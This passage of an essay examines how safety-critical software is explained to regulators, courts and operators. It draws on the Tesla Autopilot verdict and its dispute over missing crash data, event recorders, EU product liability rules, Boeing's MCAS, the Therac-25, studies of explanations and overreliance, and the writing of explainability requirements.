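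Civil courts did not examine the design in much depth either. One early lawsuit, *Estate of Jackson Musoni vs Boeing*, alleged a defective design and inadequate warnings. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight, and the families gave up punitive damages in return. Later juries therefore had little to decide except the amount of compensation.

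### Tesla's crash data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed but required the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to find it and went through a T-intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

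The judge let the jury consider two main theories of defective design, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. One was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic. The other was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car could disable Autopilot after repeated warnings, but a driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had triggered this shutoff 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

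One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed a longer lockout as a safer alternative. Tesla called the idea too speculative, but the judge left it to the jury. The proposal avoids much of Bergstra and Burgess's objection to outsiders' designs, since an expert can suggest that Autopilot stay off for longer without redesigning the car's vision software. The expert must still show that the longer lockout would have changed what this driver did.

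The plaintiffs also wanted a file called the collision snapshot, which records what the car's cameras detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, traces what happened to it. The car sent the file to Tesla within moments of the crash, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot.

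In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but the plaintiffs' forensic expert explained that this could start automatic processes, including software updates, and put the file at risk. Instead, a hacker known for reading damaged Teslas worked from a forensic copy. Within minutes, the hacker found both the key data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

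Tesla then said the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the matter "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. A Tesla software engineer had testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

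A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through them. At 62 miles an hour a car travels about 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. Stopping from that speed takes about 160 feet, even with very hard braking. If the software had braked as soon as it detected the vehicle, the car might just have stopped in time, but a warning would have left a distracted driver almost no time to react.

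Both sides welcomed the video. Tesla said it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to stop. This is plausible, because a person could have seen the end of the road much earlier than the car detected it. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the video showed that the car failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. The jury could learn from the recording what the car detected, but still had to decide what Autopilot should have done in response and how much McGee was to blame.

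In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict suggested that the jury had accepted both design theories, according to a Marquette University Law School commentary. Juries do not usually explain their verdicts, so it is hard to know how much the missing data mattered.

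In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the 2019 car was state of the art and that McGee alone caused the crash. It also objected that jurors had heard about other Autopilot accidents that were not similar enough to this one. Bloom had told them to use those accidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew. Tesla also cited a decision from earlier in 2025 in which a Florida court refused to allow punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case.

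Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $127 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

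### Event recorders

An airliner's flight recorder is built to survive a crash, and investigators can read it without relying on the manufacturer's goodwill. The Lion Air recorder stored both vane readings, and it stored the pilots' trim commands separately from automatic ones. These data were enough to show what the stabiliser did, but investigators also needed the rules of MCAS to explain why the automatic commands kept returning.

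Cars have been less open. After a fatal Tesla crash in California, Fortune (2018) reported that the car's computers held a lot of data in a format that only Tesla could read. Many cars also have a simpler event data recorder. US rules do not require carmakers to install one, but those that do must store specified data and make a tool for reading it commercially available. The standard record includes speed, accelerator and brake use for the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. At 62 miles an hour, a car moves about 45 feet between readings. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator adopted a rule extending the record to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

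This kind of data can settle some disputes. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that hit a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. But a record of the pedals cannot show whether the software recognised a pedestrian. In Europe, United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping also require a record of when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or is overridden. These records show whether the driver or the system was supposed to be driving at each moment, but the rules do not require a recording of what the cameras detected.

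For a learned controller, investigators also need the exact version of the software that was running during the crash. If an update changes the trained model, the same camera images may produce a different decision, so testing the new version will not explain the crash. The recorded inputs are of limited use if the manufacturer has discarded the model that received them.

### What lawyers want from an explanation

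The lawyer Miriam Buiten and the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Maike Schwammberger address this question in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* (2023), with liability as a main concern. A lawyer arguing about liability usually wants to know which influence made the difference to a decision and whether somebody had a duty to deal with it, while an engineer may want to know everything that influenced the decision.

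Deeks argues in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should demand explanations of machine learning and work out case by case what counts as a good one. She expects this to produce different explanations for judges, juries and defendants, and to give developers a reason to build them. Her main examples are government decisions and criminal sentencing, but the types of explanation she describes also apply to accidents.

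One type of explanation describes the model as a whole, including what its creators intended, what data they used, how they tested it and how it performed on new data. This would help a court decide whether the design was reasonable. A second type covers a particular case, and a third tries to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Deeks also notes that some models are simple enough to explain directly, though these tend to be less accurate. A manufacturer could therefore argue that an explainable alternative would have caused more accidents, and a court would need test results to judge that claim.

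Explaining a particular case fits a common legal test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the alleged fault. Suppose a learned program selects which angle-of-attack vane to use, and an aircraft dives after the left vane reads 25 degrees and the right one 4. Engineers could run the same program again with the left reading changed to 4. If the program no longer commands a dive, the dive would not have happened but for the false reading. This does not explain why the program used the left vane, or whether better training would have prevented the dive. A plaintiff who blames the training data would need a different test, in which engineers retrain the program on better data and replay the flight.

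Courts sometimes need less explanation than engineers do. If a manufacturer promised that the program would ignore any vane that disagreed with the other by more than 10 degrees, a court could tell whether the promise was broken from the two readings and the resulting command, without interpreting the model's internal numbers.

### The new European rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers cases where an injured person cannot explain a product at all. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

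Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This comes close to a legal duty of intelligibility, because a manufacturer that answered with millions of unexplained log entries could be ordered to produce a version the other side could follow.

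Article 10 allows the court to presume parts of the claim in several situations. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The product was defective. | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. |
| The product was defective. | The claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. |
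| The product was defective. | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. |
| The defect caused the damage. | The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. |
| The product was defective, the defect caused the damage, or both. | Even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, especially because of technical complexity, but shows that it is likely. |

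The last row matters most for learned controllers. As an example of excessive difficulty, the directive's introductory text describes a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove causation. It adds that claimants need not explain the system's particular characteristics to show that the difficulty exists.

Suppose a patient is injured when an infusion pump with a machine-learned air detector lets air into a vein. The patient's lawyer makes a plausible case, and the court orders the maker to hand over the pump's logs and test results. If the maker cannot produce them, the court presumes a defect. If the maker produces them but nobody can explain why the detector missed the air, the patient may still win by showing that a defect was the likely cause, unless the maker shows that the pump was not defective or that something else caused the injury.

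The first presumption could have mattered in a dispute like the one over Tesla's snapshot, because Article 10 refers to a failure to disclose and does not mention intent. A European court might still decide that the presumption no longer applied once the data had turned up.

These rules make it easier for victims to get compensation without an explanation. They also give manufacturers a financial reason to keep records and understand their products, since a company that cannot explain an accident will struggle to rebut a presumption against it. But a company could decide that paying occasional claims costs less than making its system intelligible. The hospital would then still not know when the pump might miss air again, even though the patient had been compensated.

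## What pilots and other operators need to have explained

A pilot has far less time to understand a software fault than a judge or a certification official does. If a false reading triggered the original MCAS at low speed, the software first moved the stabiliser 2.5 of its available 4.2 degrees nose-down, which took about nine seconds. If the pilot then only tapped the trim switches, MCAS paused for five seconds and moved the stabiliser the remaining distance in about six more. The stabiliser could therefore reach its limit about twenty seconds after it first moved.

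Nobody can absorb an explanation of an algorithm in that time. Operators have to learn most of what they need to know beforehand, from manuals and training, and the cockpit can add only a little, such as a warning that names the fault. Much of the algorithm is probably better left out of the manuals and training, since pilots have plenty else to remember, but Boeing left out all of it.

### What pilots knew before the first crash

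According to KNKT, neither the flight crew manuals nor the training for the 737 MAX gave any information about MCAS. Boeing's reasons were that MCAS worked in the background without pilot input, that pilots were not expected to encounter it in normal flight, and that they could use an existing procedure if it went wrong. A US rule also keeps material out of the procedures section of a flight manual if it does not bear directly on airworthiness or if the crew has no control over it. The FAA accepted Boeing's case, but in their discussions the two never considered the kind of failure that brought down the Lion Air flight.

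The existing procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving when nobody has commanded it. A false MCAS activation looked different, because the movement kept stopping and the pilots could reverse it. Boeing relied on pilots to remember the procedure, but the training for pilots moving to the 737 MAX did not review it.

Pilots who had flown the 737 NG also had reason to trust the vanes when no warning appeared. The older aircraft displayed one when its two vanes disagreed, and nobody had told these pilots that the warning did not work on most 737 MAXs.

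### How the Lion Air crews responded

When MCAS first pushed the nose down on the accident flight, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds, and the second time he took eight seconds. KNKT found this understandable, because the crew did not know MCAS existed and were reacting to the heavy column.

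They were also looking for a different fault. The false vane reading had corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays and set off his stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the opening steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. The first officer found the checklist and began reading it about four minutes later. One step was to compare the speed displays once the aircraft was in trim and stable, but MCAS kept it out of trim and unstable. The displays also differed by only about 15 knots, and under the checklist a display was unreliable if it was off by more than 20 knots.

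KNKT attributed only part of this to missing information. The first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with handling the aircraft and with choosing the right checklist. When the captain handed over control, he did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed. Still, KNKT concluded that pilots should have been told about MCAS, because knowing about it would have improved their chances.

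The previous flight is the best evidence that pilots could manage without this knowledge, but it does not show what two pilots would do alone. An off-duty 737 MAX pilot was also in the cockpit, and he told the captain that the aircraft was diving. Even with his help, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to decide that they had a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. A few minutes later the captain sensibly tested this by turning the switches back on. He saw the stabiliser start to move again almost at once and turned them off for the rest of the flight.

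That captain never found out what had gone wrong, which affected the next crew. In the aircraft's log he reported the speed and altitude warnings and a third warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or his use of the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines that feed the speed and altitude displays, tested the system and released the aircraft. The rules required the captain to report every known defect, so secrecy about MCAS was not the only reason his report was incomplete. But a pilot who knew that one bad vane could cause all of these symptoms would have known better what to report.

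### What pilots learned between the crashes

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the directive described the signs of a false vane reading, including repeated nose-down trim and a column that grew heavier. It required pilots to move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The directive did not name MCAS, though Boeing described the system in a message to airlines a few days later.

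By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots were supposed to know the signs of the failure and how to stop it. Shortly after takeoff, the reading from the left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The captain partly countered the first push and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, appear to have used them.

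This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two very short electric trim commands, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later. Bergstra and Burgess observe that it became clear only after this crash that MCAS could undermine the manual trim wheel, the pilots' last resort.

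The order of the steps mattered a great deal. A pilot who trims the aircraft fully before using the cutout switches can hold the column easily, but one who uses the switches first has to turn the wheel by hand against whatever force the air puts on the stabiliser. The directive included a note that pilots could use electric trim before switching it off, but did not make this a step in the procedure.

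### Warnings that Boeing had not tested together

The NTSB published its report in September 2019, while both investigations were still under way. The agency examined why pilots had not behaved as Boeing expected, and found part of the explanation in the simulator tests Boeing had used for its safety assessment.

Boeing imitated a false activation by moving only the simulator's stabiliser. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. They did not get the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings that a false vane reading would also have caused, so they had one problem to diagnose instead of several. On the real flights, a single vane caused all the warnings, but no display showed the pilots this.

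US rules already require cockpit alerts to be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible", including when several occur together. This legal duty to operators covers each alert but not the software behind it. A pilot may understand that the two speed displays disagree and still not know which checklist to use. The NTSB compared the two crashes with that of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where French investigators found that a series of failure messages had not helped the crew recognise that the speed probes were blocked.

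The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Two asked manufacturers, Boeing first and then all the others, to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume how pilots will respond, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- One asked the FAA to pass this on to regulators abroad.
- Two called for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for rules that require manufacturers to use them.
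- Two called for standards for diagnostic tools that tell pilots which problem to deal with first, and then for such tools in all airliners.

The last pair comes closest to a requirement for explanations in the cockpit. For MCAS, a useful tool might have told the crew that the left vane was faulty and that they should trim the aircraft, then switch off the electric trim. It would not have needed to mention MCAS. In a press release, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and what happened on the two flights. He added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it should not be read as clearing them.

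### The case for telling pilots less

Writing after both crashes, Bergstra and Burgess still thought that if any principle governs how much to tell pilots, it is to tell them as little as possible. They thought a useful design requirement for the new MCAS was that nobody should need to announce or explain its existence to pilots. They accepted that this was only an ideal, since everyone had already heard of MCAS.

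They argue that a pilot in an emergency has to work out quickly which actions are available, choose one and carry it out. This depends on how the aircraft behaves from the pilot's seat, which the engineers' view of the software may not help explain. They consider it a question for cognitive psychology whether knowing about MCAS would help, and do not think software engineers can answer it. The full algorithm would be too long for people outside software, so any explanation for pilots has to leave something out. They add that accepting a need to explain MCAS "goes hand in hand with acknowledging its potential deficiencies".

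This view has some merit. Drivers do not study their anti-lock brakes, and an airliner contains far more software than any pilot could learn. Bergstra and Burgess also suggest designs that would leave less to explain. MCAS could have switched off after two interventions and alerted the pilots to fly manually, or switched off when a pilot turned the trim wheel, much as a driver can override a car's cruise control.

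But the argument works only if someone has first established that pilots can cope with the software's failures without knowing about the software. Boeing believed it had established this for MCAS. Every safety-critical system has potential deficiencies, so by Bergstra and Burgess's reasoning the need to explain would rarely disappear. They also concede that fully informed pilots would probably have had a better chance on the Lion Air flight. They are more doubtful about the Ethiopian flight. A crew that knew the timing of MCAS might have managed to switch off the motor just before the next push, but Bergstra and Burgess consider that an admirable feat, not something to expect of a professional pilot.

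This last point suggests that "telling pilots about MCAS" covers several kinds of knowledge, which are not equally useful.

| What a pilot could know | For the original MCAS | What the pilot could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Software can tilt the stabiliser while a pilot is flying by hand. | Suspect it when the trim wheel turns unexpectedly. |
| The algorithm | One vane can trigger it, and using the trim switches allows another push five seconds later. | Predict the next push. |
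| The signs of failure | The stick shaker rattles on one side, the speed displays disagree, and nose-down trim keeps coming back. | Recognise one fault behind several warnings. |
| How to stop it | Trim the aircraft fully, then use the cutout switches and leave them off. | Keep control and land. |

KNKT describes three ways a crew could have recovered. They could have trimmed fully after every MCAS push, used the cutout switches, or stopped touching the trim switches, so that MCAS would not reset, and held the nose up with the column. The first two methods require no knowledge of the algorithm, but only a pilot who knew it would think of the third, since it means not using the control that relieves the force on the column.

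The most important things to teach therefore seem to be the signs of a failure and how to stop it. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight survived because they knew how to stop the stabiliser, but they took so long to do it because they did not know the signs. Knowing that MCAS existed would have helped them connect the signs to the remedy. A sentence or two would have been enough to tell them about it. US law now requires flight manuals to describe any system that acts on the controls without a pilot's command.

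### The training required in 2020

Bergstra and Burgess predicted that if Boeing kept to two angle-of-attack vanes, pilots would need simulator training with MCAS switched off. Without that training, they argued, Boeing would be telling pilots both that the aircraft needed MCAS and that flying without it was not hard enough to require practice.

Their paper is dated January 17, 2020, and assumes that Boeing would continue to argue against substantial new training. Boeing had in fact changed its position ten days earlier, when it recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots. The FAA made this compulsory for US airline pilots in November. In the simulator, pilots had to:

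- see MCAS act as the aircraft approached a stall, and see it move the stabiliser back during the recovery
- deal with a runaway stabiliser and fly with the manual trim wheel
- handle a false high reading from a vane during takeoff that made the airspeed unreliable
- abandon a landing and climb away with the same kind of false reading.

The forecast was therefore largely correct, although the exercises were mostly about false readings and the trim wheel, and less about how the aircraft handles without MCAS. Pilots do practise flying without MCAS, because the redesigned software shuts it down when the vanes disagree. Bergstra and Burgess had thought it implausible that the redesigned 737 MAX would return under the same type rating (the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular type of aircraft) as the 737 NG, but it did.

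Pilots learn very little about the algorithm from the exercises, but they do experience several warnings with one cause, a situation that Boeing's original simulator tests had left out.

### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 was a largely software-controlled radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, with the same operator at the controls.

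On March 21, 1986, the operator was preparing a man for treatment with an electron beam. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

A sheet attached to the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no other document explaining it. The machine classed the event as a pause, its less serious kind of stop, and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as operators usually did after a pause. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear this from outside the shielded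 room because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the intended 180. He died five months later.

*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, helps explain her decision. The machine had 64 numbered malfunctions, which the operator's manual did not mention and the maintenance manual listed without explaining. Most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 underdose malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

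A better error message might not have been enough. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant the dose was either too high or too low. If the screen had said that next to a reading of 6 units out of 202, the operator would almost certainly have concluded that the dose was too low. The reading was false because the intense beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. Leveson and Turner point out that operators can't be expected to check software without some means of detecting its errors, and at Tyler the only means left was the patient's reaction.

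The second overdose came three weeks later, after the same correction and with the same message. This time the intercom worked, and the operator heard the patient moaning, ran in and fetched the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager. This patient also died. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator remembered which keys she had pressed, and she and Hager kept trying until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. It occurred when the correction was made quickly, because the software could finish reading the prescription before the operator had finished editing it. One part of the machine was then set for X-rays and another for electrons. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster.

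Operators needed to know about the other accidents, but they did not need to understand this bug to treat patients safely. After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's staff told Hager that they knew of no others, although the company must at least have heard about an injury in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. It had also assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's burns. The hospital's staff believed this, partly because AECL had claimed that a modification made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

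The older Therac-20 offers some support for Bergstra and Burgess. It had the same bug, and students at a radiation therapy school in Chicago often triggered it with their unusual ways of editing. This only blew fuses, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The students didn't need to know anything about the software to use the machine safely. AECL eventually fitted the Therac-25 with a circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse, but it refused other requests that hospitals made in March 1987, for a printed record of what the machine had done and for access to its source code. A physicist like Hager could have used both, but neither would have helped an operator about to press the "P" key.

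### Experiments on explanations for operators

Experiments can compare how operators perform with better and worse explanations, a comparison that accidents don't allow. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 controlled experiments in which people worked with automation that displayed more or less of its inner workings. More transparency generally improved their performance and situational awareness without adding to their workload. The benefits were clearest when people supervised the automation or had to accept or reject its proposals.

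This is hard to apply to MCAS, which did not propose actions to pilots. A pilot was flying by hand when a function nobody had told them about began to move the stabiliser. The review supports showing operators what automation is doing when their job is to oversee it, but its findings apply less clearly to someone who has to discover in a few seconds that the automation is acting at all.

An explanation can also make people trust a system that is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Some saw only a model's prediction, and others also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. For some patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased model,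 such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73 percent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have revealed the bias by showing that the model relied on the wrong areas. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants were trained professionals working without an alarm sounding, so a similar image in a cockpit would probably help pilots no more.

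Bansal and colleagues (2021) found a stronger version of the problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* More than 1,500 people recruited online judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the system's confidence.

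The result depends on how much work it takes to check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. When a maze was easy, an explanation made little difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. When it was hard, an explanation that made mistakes easy to spot reduced over-reliance. None of these people were trained operators, and solving a maze is very different from flying an aircraft. But the finding fits the Therac-25 case, in which the operator had no quick way to check the number on her screen. It also supports cockpit displays that show the pilot both vane readings over displays that describe the result the software computed from them.

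## How responsible software engineering would make explicability a requirement

Regulators, courts and pilots need different explanations of the same software, and a manufacturer is unlikely to produce all of them unless somebody requires it to. Bergstra and Burgess thought that responsible software engineering might eventually require them. They took the idea from Schieferdecker's *Responsible Software Engineering* (2020), a short chapter in a book on software quality.

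### What Schieferdecker proposed

Schieferdecker, who was then at Germany's research ministry, argues that software has become a public good and that people's trust in it now depends more on acceptance than on technical quality. She wants engineers to organise their work around values as well as methods. Her version of responsible software engineering has five parts:

1. **Sustainability by design.** People in power examine the values that go into software, including its use of energy and its handling of data.
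2. **Techno-social responsibility.** The software community works out how digital business models affect society and shapes them to fit agreed principles.
3. **Responsible technology development.** Society funds research that serves its goals, such as the United Nations' goals for sustainable development.
4. **State-of-the-art engineering.** Every project uses methods that suit its purpose and the harm its software could do.
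5. **A Weizenbaum oath.** Professionals commit themselves to general principles for building and using software. The name honours Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer pioneer who became a critic of how people used computers.

The fourth part applies most directly to a project like MCAS, but it may not add much. Boeing could have pointed to DO-178C as the state of the art for airliner software, and software can meet that standard even if no outsider understands how it works. Elsewhere in the chapter, Schieferdecker goes further and wants engineers to be able to trace goals and responsibilities as well as features, so that someone could find out why a function exists and who is responsible for it.

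She relies on three existing sets of rules for ethical principles: the European expert group's guidelines, the AI4People principles and the Algo.Rules, which the think tank iRights.Lab developed with outside experts. The word "explicability" appears in her chapter only in quotations from the first two. She does not define it, say who it is for or specify how much explanation is enough.

The Algo.Rules are closer to something an engineer could use. Four of the nine matter most here:

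- A person or organisation must always be responsible for the system's effects.
- Somebody must document and assess the system's objectives and expected impact before implementation.
- The system's decision-making processes must always be comprehensible.
- If a decision is questionable or affects someone's rights, people must be able to request an explanation and file a complaint.

The first and third of these correspond to accountability and intelligibility, the two parts of explicability. The documentation rule would have required Boeing to write down what MCAS was for, which outsiders had trouble finding out. The complaint rule would have helped the hospitals that asked the maker of the Therac-25 about their patients' injuries and received only assurances.

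But the rules don't specify who must be able to comprehend the system. A company could reply that its own programmers do, and their wording wouldn't rule this out. Schieferdecker recognised the general problem of putting such rules into practice, which she called an "open field", and warned that they would remain ineffective without good implementation.

### Does better engineering produce better explanations?

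Bergstra and Burgess expected that thinking about how to remove software process flaws might help engineers produce explainable algorithms. They did not argue for this, but we can check it against the four flaws they suspected in the MCAS project by asking, for each one, whether an outsider would have had a better explanation if Boeing had avoided it.

To justify classifying MCAS at safety level B, Boeing's engineers would have had to document which failure they had in mind, the information FAA officials most needed. However, Bergstra and Burgess thought that a properly functioning MCAS belonged at level C or below, where DO-178C requires less evidence. Correcting the flaw could therefore have made the aircraft safer while giving FAA officials less evidence to review.

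If Boeing had properly compared the airliner's system with the military tanker's, recorded the comparison and sent it to officials, many of them could have learned from one page that the airliner's version had the same name but fewer safeguards. If its engineers had simply copied the tanker's safeguards instead, they would have produced no new explanation, but there would have been fewer dangerous failures to explain.

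The clearest improvement would have been to replace the vague goal of making one aircraft feel like another with a list of required column forces. An official, a judge or a pilot could learn from the list what the software is for, and a test pilot could check it, although it would still not show what happens when a vane breaks.

The last suspected flaw is that Boeing did too little research to justify such large stabiliser movements. Adequate research would have supplied the missing safety analysis of the 2.5-degree limit, and regulators and courts could have used that analysis. The research would hardly have helped pilots, although a weaker MCAS would have.

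The expectation therefore holds fairly well for regulators and courts, if someone gives them the results. Boeing's record of the test pilot's slow response, for example, never reached the FAA. The expectation is weak for pilots, because none of the four corrections produces anything written for them. Nor does any of the corrections result in a named person who must answer for the design.

Bergstra and Burgess may not have seen this as a serious gap. In their concluding remarks, they divide the constraints on a new MCAS into intrinsic ones, which guarantee safety and compliance with the rules, and extrinsic ones, such as ease of training and passenger comfort. They put explicability to customers in the second group. That makes sense for an airline choosing which aircraft to buy, but for a crew with a broken vane, the explanation helps keep the aircraft safe.

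They also wondered whether anyone could specify the new MCAS in simple terms for a large audience. The FAA's public summary suggests that this is possible, largely because the new version does less.

### Writing the requirement down

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019), a requirements engineering paper published a year before Schieferdecker's chapter, proposed a way to fill in what the chapter leaves out. It gives engineers a template with five blanks: the system, the group that needs the explanation, the context, the thing to be explained and the aspect of it that matters. For MCAS, one version might require the system to be explainable to airline pilots who are flying by hand just after takeoff, with respect to how they can stop repeated nose-down trim.

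The template makes it difficult to write merely that a system must be "comprehensible", but it does not help anyone choose what to put in the blanks. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a study of a clinical AI project, reports the criticism that the template leaves open what needs explaining.

A functional requirement states what software must do, such as move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. A non-functional requirement states how well or in what manner it must do this, such as reliably or securely. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, treat explainability as non-functional. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, disagree, after comparing what lawyers, users and machine learning engineers want from explanations.

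Engineers can assign a function, such as displaying both vane readings, to a particular component and test whether it works. Whether pilots understand the display depends on the manual, their training and the other alarms, so no single component can guarantee that they will. A project probably needs a non-functional requirement for this understanding, and functional requirements for the displays, logs and manuals that are supposed to produce it.

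Before writing explicability requirements, engineers have to find out what people need explained, a step called elicitation. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with asking them directly. People tend to agree that they want an explanation because the drawbacks don't occur to them, and their answers about imaginary situations can be unreliable. In an industrial study the paper describes, interviews yielded the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys produced more needs overall but with more repetition. Participants came up with further needs when researchers let them talk freely first and then showed them a list of categories. Researchers have also looked for signs of confusion in biometric data, so far without reliable results.

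These methods would have missed the most important need in the MCAS case, because pilots could not ask about software they had never heard of. Starting from a list of failures seems better for a safety-critical system. Engineers could put operators in a simulator, cause each failure in turn and note what the operators misunderstand. Boeing did roughly this, unintentionally, in a 2012 simulator session.

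The next problem is how to word the requirement. Obaidi and colleagues asked 20 practitioners to rate 21 properties of a good explainability requirement and kept ten. Several overlap, such as clarity, readability and understandability, but three matter a great deal for testing. A requirement should be verifiable, meaning that an objective test can show whether the system meets it. It should be complete, stating the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. It should also cover only one aspect, so that a single test result is enough to judge it.

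They also tested a tool that uses a language model to draft requirements and check them against the ten properties. Six practitioners averaged 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with the tool and 1 minute 51 seconds without it. Ratings by eighteen software developers showed no significant difference in quality. One of the weakest drafts required a mathematics app to provide explanations that would make its interface easier to understand. It did not specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check them.

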